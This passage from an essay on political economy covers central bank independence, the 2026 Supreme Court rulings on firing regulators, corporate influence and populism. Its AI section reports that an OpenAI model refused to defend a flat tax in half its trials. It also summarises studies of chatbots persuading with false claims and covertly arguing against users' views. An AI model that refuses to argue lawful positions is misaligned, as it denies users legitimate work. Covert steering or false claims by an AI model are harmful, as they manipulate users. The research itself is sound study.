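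Governments can also use constraints as an excuse. A minister who already wants to cut spending can say that the lenders insist on it. In some accounts of the Irish crisis, Trichet demanded full payment for bondholders from the start. But Eichengreen reports that others blame Irish officials, who underestimated the losses and resisted imposing them on investors.

Karremans concludes that the austerity of the early 2010s was a political choice. Centre-right governments pursued it with more determination, and fiscal conservatives led the largest euro countries in the winter of 2011 to 2012, when governments made key decisions about the euro. Different parties were in power during the pandemic, when the EU borrowed jointly to pay for a recovery. If he is right, voters across the euro area together had more control over austerity than their governments admitted, although Irish and Greek voters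 could not vote out the German government.

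## Delegation to central banks and independent regulators

Investors and old debts limit governments, but governments also limit themselves. Many have given a central bank control of interest rates and a regulator control of water or electricity prices, and promised not to interfere. These bodies are called independent agencies because they make binding decisions although nobody elects them and ministers cannot directly instruct them. The usual defence of this delegation is that a government sometimes gets more of what its voters want by giving up the power to make these decisions itself.

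### Why a government might give up control of inflation

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built the standard model of it in 1983. Workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. A government that wants more output therefore has a reason to create more inflation than people expect.

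In the model, the government chooses inflation, π, to make this loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(y − y* − k)²

Here y is output, y* is its normal level, and k is how far above normal the government would like it to be. The weight λ shows how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Output exceeds its normal level only if inflation is higher than people expected (πᵉ), and b is the extra output from each point of surprise:

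y = y* + b(π − πᵉ)

Putting the second equation into the first gives a loss of π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)². People have already set their wages, so the government treats πᵉ as fixed and raises inflation until a little more would cost as much as it gains. That happens where the derivative is zero:

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

But people can work out what inflation the government will choose, and they come to expect it. Then πᵉ equals π, the surprise disappears, and the equation reduces to π = λbk.

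This example uses λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, with inflation and output in per cent. If people expected no inflation, the government would choose 1.33 per cent and raise output by 1.33 per cent. Knowing this, people would expect 1.33 per cent, and the government would then choose 1.78. The process stops at 2 per cent, where the extra output from another surprise would no longer outweigh the harm from higher inflation. The country then has 2 per cent inflation and no extra output. Its loss is 12, compared with 8 if inflation were zero and output the same. The government would gain from a promise of zero inflation if people believed it, but they would not.

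In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. If the banker's weight on output relative to inflation is λ = 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4 per cent, and the loss by the government's own standard falls to 8.16. But this banker does less to protect output in a crisis. If an oil shock would cut output by 3 per cent, the government would let inflation rise from 2 to 3 per cent, and output would fall by only 2 per cent. The conservative banker would let inflation rise only to about 0.7 per cent, and output would fall by 2.7 per cent. Rogoff concluded that the banker should dislike inflation more than society does, but should not ignore output.

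Alan Blinder, who was vice chair of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), in the 1990s, wrote that he had never seen the temptation in practice. Central bankers can simply decide not to aim for more than normal output. Then k is zero and so is the inflation bias, whatever λ is. Bennett McCallum raised an objection in 1995 that is harder to answer. He argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that wants to surprise people can overrule or replace the central banker. Delegation therefore works only if elected politicians can't easily take the power back, but democratic control requires that they be able to.

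### Majone's case for regulators

In the 1990s the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the same reasoning to regulation. A company that has laid water pipes cannot dig them up and leave, so a government can win votes by forcing the price of water down until it barely covers running costs. Investors foresee this, so they invest less or demand a higher return. A regulator whose members don't face election can more credibly promise them a fair price. The 25-year water contract in the earlier example served the same purpose, but a regulator can revise a price that turns out to be too generous.

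Credibility alone doesn't make an agency legitimate. Majone proposed that agencies decide only matters of efficiency, where a good policy can leave everyone better off, and that they give reasons for their decisions and let courts review them. He left redistribution, which takes from some people to give to others, to elected majorities. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix objected in 2006 that most regulation affects efficiency and also redistributes. A stricter product standard may help consumers in general but close some factories, and even when everyone gains, someone has to decide who gains most.

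Central banks tested Majone's line after 2008. With interest rates near zero, they created money and bought bonds to bring down long-term rates. The Bank of England had bought £375 billion of bonds by the end of 2012, which also raised the prices of shares and other assets. The Bank reported that year that the top 5 per cent of households held about 40 per cent of the financial assets outside pension funds. A 2018 working paper for the Bank by Bunn, Pugh and Yeates estimated that its bond purchases and interest rate cuts together had made the poorest tenth of households about £3,000 wealthier each and the richest tenth about £350,000 wealthier. But relative inequality hardly changed, because the rich had so much more to begin with, and the policy also saved jobs.

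Majone could reply that every change in interest rates moves money between savers and borrowers, and that Parliament was free to tax the gains. Both points are fair, but the first makes his distinction a matter of degree, and the second relies on elected politicians to correct the distribution afterwards, which in Britain they mostly didn't do. Politicians were also more involved in the decision than the Bank's independence suggests. Chancellors authorised the purchases, and the Treasury promised to cover any losses.

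### Depoliticization and its uses

Critics think this distance is often the purpose of delegation. In 2001, the British political scientist Peter Burnham defined depoliticization as placing "at one remove the political character of decision-making". He argued that ministers keep indirect influence while others take the blame. The chancellor still sets the Bank of England's inflation target and appoints its governor and several members of the committee that sets interest rates. The 1998 act that made the Bank independent also lets the Treasury give it orders in extreme economic circumstances, though the Treasury has not yet done so.

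In 2006 Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguished three forms of depoliticization. A government can give a decision to an institution, as Britain did with interest rates in 1997. It can tie itself to a rule, as Britain did in 1990 by joining the European exchange-rate system. Membership let ministers tell employers and unions that devaluation would not rescue them from the effects of high wage settlements. Or a government can try to persuade people that there is nothing to decide, as Tony Blair did in 2005 when he told his party that people might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer as debate globalisation.

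Some of these forms are easier to undo than others. Parliament can repeal an agency's powers, and currency traders ended the exchange-rate rule in a day in September 1992. A claim that there is no alternative involves no law that could be repealed, and it lasts as long as people believe it.

Colin Hay argued in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) that politicians had helped discredit themselves. Models like Barro and Gordon's assume that elected governments are likely to cheat, and ministers who use this assumption to justify delegation encourage voters to believe it. Some voters later turned to parties that promised to take decisions back.

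Shedding blame is harder than the theory implies. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, 25 years after ministers gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Conservative ministers criticised the Bank, but their party still suffered the worst defeat in its history in 2024, after a campaign in which the cost of living was a leading issue. The theory's claim about motives is also hard to test, because a minister who sincerely wants low inflation and one who wants a scapegoat would both make the central bank independent.

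### Does independence lower inflation?

The most famous evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7 per cent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Independence had no visible relation to growth, unemployment or the size of swings in output. It therefore seemed to lower inflation without harming the rest of the economy. But the missing relation with output swings also counts against Rogoff's model, in which a conservative central banker should make those swings larger.

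A comparison of sixteen countries cannot establish whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector that dislikes inflation may produce both an independent bank and low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on stable prices under almost any law. Campillo and Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

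Newer studies cover many more countries. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) examined 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence, especially in democracies. Following countries over time removes some, but not all, of the doubt about national culture, since a government that has decided to fight inflation may change the law and cut its deficit in the same year.

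Central banks can also be less independent in practice than in law. Davide Romelli's index of central bank laws, extended to 2023, shows legal independence still rising on average. Yet Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and the bank cut interest rates while inflation was rising. Inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

It may therefore be better to study political pressure than statutes. Thomas Drechsel (2024) counted contacts between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns to identify the effects of such pressure. He found that it raised prices strongly and for years, with no sign of a lasting gain in output. This is close to what Barro and Gordon predicted, although the method relies heavily on one president.

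### Tucker's conditions

Even a central bank that reliably lowers inflation might have too much power. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried in *Unelected Power* (2018) to say when a democracy may delegate to people it cannot vote out. His main conditions are these:

- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough for outsiders to check whether the agency has met it.
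- Society's preferences about that goal are fairly stable.
- Elected politicians would struggle to keep to the goal themselves.
- The agency's tools can be expected to work, and experts outside it can judge how it uses them.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.
- Legislators are able and willing to supervise it.

Tucker also wants the law to set the agency's powers and how it votes. He wants the agency to publish the principles it follows, and he wants everyone to know in advance who decides what in an emergency.

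Setting interest rates to meet an inflation target satisfies the conditions fairly easily. It is doubtful that large bond purchases satisfy the fifth condition, or that the European Central Bank's (ECB's) opposition to losses for bondholders in Ireland did. The ECB is also the hardest to overrule, because changing its mandate takes a treaty that every EU member has to ratify. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, does not easily satisfy the first condition, because its founding law requires it to stop "unfair" methods of competition but largely leaves it to define them.

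The condition about stable preferences is the hardest to apply. Once elected officials delegate a decision, parties have less reason to argue about it, and changes in what people want become harder to see.

### Two rulings on who can fire regulators

Americans have taken power back from a central bank before. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832. Jackson then easily won re-election, which sealed the bank's end. Congress did not create the Fed until 1913, after a series of financial panics that Roberts blames in large part on Jackson. Congress could still change the Fed's powers by an ordinary law.

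Donald Trump has instead tried to change who runs the Federal Reserve. He has demanded lower interest rates throughout his second term. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, of committing mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. Trump announced that he had fired her, which no president had tried to do to a governor in the Fed's 111 years. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause", and a court kept Cook in her job while she sued. In January 2026 the administration also opened a criminal investigation of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, which it later dropped, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

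On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided Cook's case and a related one about the FTC. In the FTC case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the court held by six to three that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. Sherman (2026) notes in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that the reasoning extends to the bodies that oversee labour relations and product safety.

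They argue that an official whom the president can't fire breaks the chain of delegation from voters. The Court relied on James Madison, who said in 1789 that officials should depend on the president "and the President on the community". This is a serious democratic argument, and it contradicts Majone, who thought that breaking the chain made an agency's promises credible. But voters elect Congress too, and Congress had chosen to protect the commissioners from being fired. The ruling moves formal control from one elected branch to another, and voters gain effective control only if the president uses the power as they want.

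The Court treated the Fed differently, by five votes to four. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1790 that a national bank's directors had to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Barro and Gordon made roughly the same point almost two centuries later. Roberts reasoned that if any past misstep were enough to remove a governor, governors would keep that in mind when they voted. The alleged cause must therefore show real unfitness, not just a wish for a "more congenial" successor.

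History explains the Fed's exception better than the need for commitment does, since investors in regulated industries also need to trust a regulator's promises. The exception may also be narrow. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the Court did not decide how much executive power the Fed can use without its governors losing their protection from removal. The Fed also supervises banks, which looks much like the FTC's work.

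### Where the dispute stands

The Court kept Cook in office only because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause to remove her. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his top economic adviser and two of his appointees. In November Cook refused to take part, and her lawyer called the committee "a façade", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is set for 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026), and officials have threatened to hold it without her.

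The Fed has done the opposite of what Trump wants. In September its rate-setting committee, led by Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell as chair, voted unanimously for the first interest rate rise in three years, according to *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026). Investors expect another rise on 9 December. *Trump says Kevin Warsh called to praise economy* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that Trump criticised the September rise but blamed the committee as a whole, not Warsh. Delegation can evidently help a president avoid blame even when he dislikes the result.

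The conflict suggests that Trump has not controlled interest rates so far. But the September rise was an easy decision, because prices excluding food and energy had risen 3.3 per cent in the year to September, well above the Fed's 2 per cent inflation target, and few central bankers would have cut rates. Pressure might matter more when the figures are ambiguous. Trump has said that he called Warsh before rate decisions, and Warsh will not discuss their conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the calls had any effect.

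The midterm elections in November made it harder for Trump to replace Fed governors. Democrats won the Senate, which has to confirm new governors, and they will probably block anyone they think is too close to the White House, according to *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026). Powell has stayed on as a governor and can remain until January 2028. If Trump fires Cook again, the courts may finally have to decide what counts as cause. Even if he wins, the seat may stay empty instead of going to someone who would vote for lower rates.

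## Corporate power and managed public opinion

A regulator that takes no orders from ministers may still depend on the industry it regulates for data and staff. Sheldon Wolin saw such ties as part of a much larger corporate role in government. He argued in *Democracy Incorporated* (2008) that corporations had become a partner, even the dominant one, in governing the United States, and that elections did not threaten them because most citizens had stopped paying attention.

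### Wolin's inverted totalitarianism

Wolin introduced the term "inverted totalitarianism" in a 2003 article of that name in *The Nation*. He thought American government shared the Nazis' drive for unlimited power but pursued it by opposite means. The Nazis kept the public mobilised and expected an enthusiastic yes at every plebiscite, whereas under inverted totalitarianism the goal is "a politically demobilized society that hardly votes at all". Wolin recalled that after the attacks of September 2001, President Bush asked Americans to "unite, consume and fly", when a wartime leader would normally have asked for sacrifices.

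Wolin also argued that Nazi Germany subordinated big firms to the regime, whereas corporate power dominated the political establishment in the United States. He considered leaders less important in the American system, too. Hess (2008), in *Book of the Week*, quotes his view that the leader is "not the architect of the system but its product".

Wolin called the technique "managed democracy". *Chalmers Johnson on Our ‘Managed Democracy’*, a review by one of Wolin's former students, describes several parts of it. Campaigning goes on all year until it bores people. Disputes over matters such as gay marriage divide voters who might otherwise notice a common economic interest, and Wolin thought these disputes "are not framed to be resolved". Privatization moves public services to companies. Private media spread the official version of events without orders from the state. Wolin did not think anybody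 had planned this.

The comparison with totalitarianism is the weakest part of the argument. Hess, who admires the book, admits that it might seem "exaggerated and Orwellian". Wolin knew that America had no concentration camps, but terror was a major feature of the regimes he had in mind. Hannah Arendt, whose work made the concept famous, called terror the essence of totalitarian rule. Wolin was also able to publish his book with a university press, and the opposition won the presidency six months later.

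Wolin's claim that business dominates government while the public stays passive doesn't depend on the comparison, but it fits the early 2000s better than the present. American turnout has since recovered, and Donald Trump built his political career on mass rallies. His government has also given firms orders, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. The Supreme Court even resolved the issue of gay marriage in 2015, after a large change in public opinion.

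### The firm as a political institution

Crouch reached a similar conclusion without the comparison. In *Post-Democracy* he called the global firm the key institution of the post-democratic world. A multinational has a hierarchy, a great deal of money and a department for dealing with governments, unlike the firm in an economics textbook, which is one seller among many and has to accept the market price. Crouch thought governments had lost confidence in their own way of working and begun to imitate firms, for instance by buying services through contracts and hiring consultants.

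Crouch developed the point in *The Strange Non-Death of Neoliberalism* (2011). He argued that politicians who praised free markets often handed power to a few giant companies, so the usual debate about state and market left out the most important participants. The bank rescues of 2008 fit his argument, since in a textbook market a badly run bank would have failed.

Firms have the structural power that Lindblom described even without any contact with ministers, but Crouch and Wolin were mostly concerned with the effects of such contact.

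### Donations, lobbyists and contracts

American companies may spend as much as they like on election advertising, provided they do not coordinate it with candidates. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and his colleagues were surprised by how little they spent. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. That would have been a very low price if donations could buy policy. In 2003 the researchers reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that donations usually had no detectable effect. Money does not reliably win elections either. In 2025 Elon Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin supreme court race, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

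Donating seems to improve people's access to senior congressional officials. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. A meeting doesn't guarantee a legislator's vote, but legislators who mostly meet donors will hear mainly about donors' problems.

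The evidence on lobbying is also mixed. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. Usually policy did not change, but if the existing rules already favour business, a stalemate is a success for business. Much lobbying also consists of helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyists, for example by supplying drafts and figures. In the earlier water example, the officials had no figures of their own and used the company's.

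Firms also hire people who used to work in government, and it is hard to tell whether they are paying for knowledge or for connections. In 2012, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. Banning moves between government and business would have a drawback, however, since a financial regulator that can't hire bankers will understand banks less well.

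Contracting out may be the channel of corporate power with the most lasting effects. Wolin treated privatization as the main tool of managed democracy, and Crouch worried that it erodes the state's competence. A ministry that hands over a service loses the staff who knew how to run it, so it is less able to judge the next contract. In Britain, for example, the government had to pay to keep hospitals and prisons running when Carillion, a construction and services company with more than 400 public contracts, collapsed in January 2018.

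But governments can take services back. In 2014, Britain gave private companies much of the probation service in England and Wales, which supervises offenders outside prison. Ministers kept formal control throughout, and after years of bad results they returned the work to the state in 2021.

### Why business does best on quiet issues

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Wolin's theory of managed democracy. Under the theory, political apathy counts as evidence that managed democracy is working, and fierce argument about immigration or abortion counts as evidence that citizens have been diverted. Wolin also denied that there was a plan, so the absence of one would not refute him.

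The American political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the testable claim that business loses much of its political advantage once the public takes an interest in an issue, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A takeover can cost thousands of jobs, but the rules are technical and most voters never think about them. Parties therefore left the subject largely to organised managers, who usually got what they wanted. Dutch managers chose to keep their takeover defences, while French managers gave theirs up. Culpepper thought managers owed this success more to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference than to donations.

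People may be quiet about an issue because they are content or because they see no point in raising it. Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana for *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought such a law. The company's reputation alone seems to have kept the subject off the agenda for years.

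A 2020 ballot measure in California does not fit Culpepper's argument so well. Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on the measure, which let them treat their drivers as contractors instead of employees. Few issues in the state got more publicity that autumn, and the companies won with 59 per cent of the vote. One explanation, from an article Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen published that year, is that platform companies have millions of customers who like the service and may side with the company when a government threatens it. If they are right, publicity is a weaker check on these companies than on a steelmaker.

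### Can companies manage what people think?

Media companies can shift some votes. American cable operators added Fox News at different times in the late 1990s, often for reasons unrelated to local politics. This let Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compare towns that had the channel by 2000 with similar towns that did not. They estimated that Fox raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, a small effect but large enough to have decided Florida, and therefore the presidency, that year.

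AI models raise the question again because they can argue with each person individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21.

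The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

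When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

People in such experiments have agreed to a conversation that most voters would never start. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion, which is closer to what Wolin feared. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

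This is good evidence that a company can't easily steer its users without their noticing. The covert chatbot could only act when users brought up economic policy, though, and most people don't discuss that very often. A company could have its chatbot raise the subject, but then more users might notice. The 1-point effect is also at least as large as that of Fox News, although it is a change in opinion on one policy and not in votes.

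The evidence is mixed on whether telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them protects them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a disclosure reduced persuasion on British policy issues. A similar warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. The two studies covered different topics, and people may hold a political opinion more firmly once they know that someone is trying to change it.

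A company that builds a model also decides which positions the model will argue for, whoever is using it. While preparing the disclosure experiment, the researchers asked an OpenAI model to defend a flat tax that might cost poorer people more, and it refused in 5 of 10 trial runs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could strengthen as well as weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but that one model almost entirely refused to promote them. That refusal is probably good for the public, but it is also a private company's decision about political speech. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every campaign had equal access to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared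 seven suppliers' models and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

So far there is little sign of AI persuasion in election results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the laboratory results carried over to the real world, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using the technology with visible effects. American campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). However, an effect of a percentage point or so would be very hard to detect in an election result.

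Persuasion also differs from management. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Wolin feared manipulation. The distinction is harder to apply when a chatbot gives 37 reasons in 15 minutes and the user can't tell which are true.

### AI companies and the American government

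The companies that build these models, their executives and their investors now also fund political groups. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state laws on AI and favors light national rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

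This supports an old objection to theories of corporate rule, that firms disagree with one another. If two groups of AI companies finance opposing candidates, voters still get a choice, perhaps a clearer one than the parties would have offered. But the disagreement has limits, since none of these companies finances candidates who would shut the industry down. Business can also be weak when it is united. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied issues that united American business and found that Congress tended to follow public opinion on them. Such issues are usually prominent, so voters are watching, which complements Culpepper's argument.

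AI companies are also becoming suppliers to the state. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A supplier can influence how the government uses its product. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the company went to court. Anthropic could be described as a private firm trying to overrule an elected government, or as one protecting citizens from surveillance they had never voted for.

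The government then showed its power over the same company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

This is difficult to reconcile with Wolin's claim that corporations are the dominant partner, because a firm that dominated the state would not have to take its best products off the market on an agency's orders. The case is less clear under the earlier test for ceremonial offices, under which it also matters whether a change lasts. The government changed the outcome, but only for 19 days, and the dates alone don't show which side gave way.

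State control of companies does not amount to popular control either. Officials applied a law about exports to a question that Congress had not settled, and the public had little chance to say what it wanted. Voters may have approved, but a company and an agency can bargain over a decision without consulting anyone else.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the American historian Jill Lepore, inspired by Arendt, argues that rule by machine is replacing constitutional democracy. She describes a state in which corporations control the machines and people live under "machines that are making decisions" rather than a government they have consented to (quoted in Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control*, 2026). Her history begins in the late 1950s, when campaigns started to use computers to study voters. She told the Faculty of Arts and Sciences at Harvard, her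 university, that campaigning with the best available tools is "not a terrible idea", but she worries that politicians will stop talking to constituents once they can extract what they need from data.

Lepore's claim, like Crouch's, is hard to disprove because she says the process is not complete. The persuasion experiments also suggest that machines are less able to manage opinion covertly than her account of politics as digital manipulation implies. Her point about lost conversation holds up better, because it doesn't depend on machines changing anyone's mind. It resembles Mair's complaint about parties that relied on focus groups.

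She expects people to rebel, and Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* reports her view that the fight over data centres may be where the machine stops. That would be consistent with Culpepper's findings, because residents can see a data centre and complain to the council that has to approve it, whereas few will ever learn what a model has refused to argue for.

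## Populism as a response to decisions taken out of politics

Lepore expects people to rebel against rule by machines. Many political scientists think people began rebelling against unelected decision-makers decades ago by voting for populist parties. In a 2021 lecture, the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called populism "an illiberal democratic response to undemocratic liberalism".

He uses "undemocratic liberalism" to describe policies that elected politicians adopted lawfully but hardly discussed with voters, or handed over to courts, central banks and the European Union. His examples extend well beyond economics. For decades, west European governments recruited foreign workers and later admitted their families without making immigration an election issue. The EU's banking union moved responsibility for banks from national to European level. Key parts of it were settled in 2014, only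 months before a European election in which the main parties could have asked voters about it.

Populists reply that the people should decide everything. They see society as divided between a pure people and a corrupt elite, and think politics should carry out the people's will. Mudde considers populism democratic because it demands majority rule, and illiberal because it accepts no limits on the majority, such as minority rights or independent courts.

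The backlash hypothesis is that when the main parties agree and important decisions move to bodies voters can't change, discontented voters turn to parties that attack the whole arrangement instead of to the ordinary opposition. If this is right, populists should gain support after the main parties converge, mainly among people whose views those parties have dropped. Populists should then lose support when a main party takes up those views.

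Mudde's own history complicates this, because he doesn't think politicians used to listen more. Postwar elites were paternalistic, and most people accepted that because churches, schools and unions had taught them to. Later generations were more educated and less deferential. Voters might therefore have rebelled because they expected more control, even if they had never had much of it.

### Mair's divided party system

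Andeweg traces how Peter Mair's view of populism changed. In 1995 Katz and Mair treated right-wing populism as something that naturally follows party cartels. Around 2002 Mair also called established parties populist, especially Tony Blair's Labour, which claimed to govern for the people as a whole. By 2009 he expected party systems to split between established parties that governed responsibly but stopped responding to voters, and populists that responded to voters but could not govern responsibly. In 2011 he contrasted parties that deliver but no longer seem to represent anyone with parties that "claim to represent, but don't deliver".

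Kriesi (2014), in *The populist challenge*, found this too static. He saw no reason why most voters should keep choosing parties they felt did not represent them. New parties could take up neglected conflicts, especially between the winners and losers of globalisation, and then either force the old parties to adapt or enter government themselves. Even a joke campaign could succeed. In 2010 the comedian Jón Gnarr promised Reykjavik's voters that he would break all his promises, and he became mayor after his party came first with 35 per cent of the vote.

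Events have mostly supported Kriesi. By Mudde's count, populist parties won an average of about a quarter of the vote across the EU countries and Britain in the last national elections before 2021. Several have governed. Giorgia Meloni's party won the Italian election of 2022 after years of attacking the EU, and her government then cut the deficit much as the EU wanted. Mair might have answered that she had changed sides, which left room for the next challenger.

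Kriesi also pointed out that Mair's explanation covers only western Europe. Parties in central and eastern Europe had never formed strong ties to voters, so the loss of such ties cannot explain populism there. Populists in the region drew on anger about corruption and poor government. Hungary and Poland, the most famous cases of populists in power, are therefore weak evidence that voters rebel when established parties stop representing them.

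### Do voters leave parties that agree?

Jae-Jae Spoon and Heike Klüver found in 2019 that European voters were more likely to switch from mainstream to non-mainstream parties when the mainstream parties' programmes had converged. Zack Grant's 2021 work suggests that convergence matters most when the economy is weak. Both findings fit the hypothesis that populism is a response to decisions being taken out of politics, although parties may agree more or less in office than their programmes suggest.

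The euro crisis should have been a good test of this explanation, because lenders supervised the budgets of several countries and changes of government there altered rather little. Mudde compared the last election before the crisis with the first one after it. Populist parties gained 4.7 percentage points on average, and only 0.1 points more in the euro area. In three of the five countries that received EU bailouts, their vote did not change. Mudde suspects a delayed reaction. In Portugal, for example, the radical-right party Chega was founded in 2019 and won almost 23 per cent of the vote in 2025. That may be a late effect of the bailout, but it came more than a decade later and could have many other causes.

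The hypothesis also depends on which views the main parties have neglected. The economist Laurenz Guenther calls the distance between voters' attitudes and those of their representatives a "political representation gap". He compared how citizens and members of parliament in 27 European countries answered the same questions. The two groups were close on economic policy, but on cultural questions such as immigration and crime, the average member of parliament was about one standard deviation more liberal than the average voter, and right-wing populist parties filled the gap.

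This fits Mudde's account better than Crouch's, since Crouch expected elites to defy the public mainly over the economy. But members of parliament may share their voters' opinions on taxes and still be unable to act on them, and a comparison of attitudes would not show that loss of control.

Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi found no evidence in 2023 that mainstream parties reduced the radical right's support by moving towards its position on immigration. If people vote for the radical right because of a gap between their views on immigration and those of mainstream parties, closing that gap would be expected to bring them back. However, the effect is hard to isolate because parties often move when they are already losing votes. Voters may also doubt that a party that ignored them for twenty years has changed its mind.

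### Austerity, imports and robots

Economists have concentrated on what made voters discontented. Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, studied the welfare cuts that the British government began in 2010. The annual loss per working-age adult ranged from about £914 in Blackpool to £177 in the City of London. He compared changes in support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, between districts that lost a lot and districts that lost little.

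Fetzer estimates that austerity raised UKIP's vote share by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Places that voted for UKIP also tended to vote Leave in the 2016 referendum, and from this he calculated that Leave's share could have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts. Leave won with 51.9 per cent, so a drop of 2 points would have changed the result.

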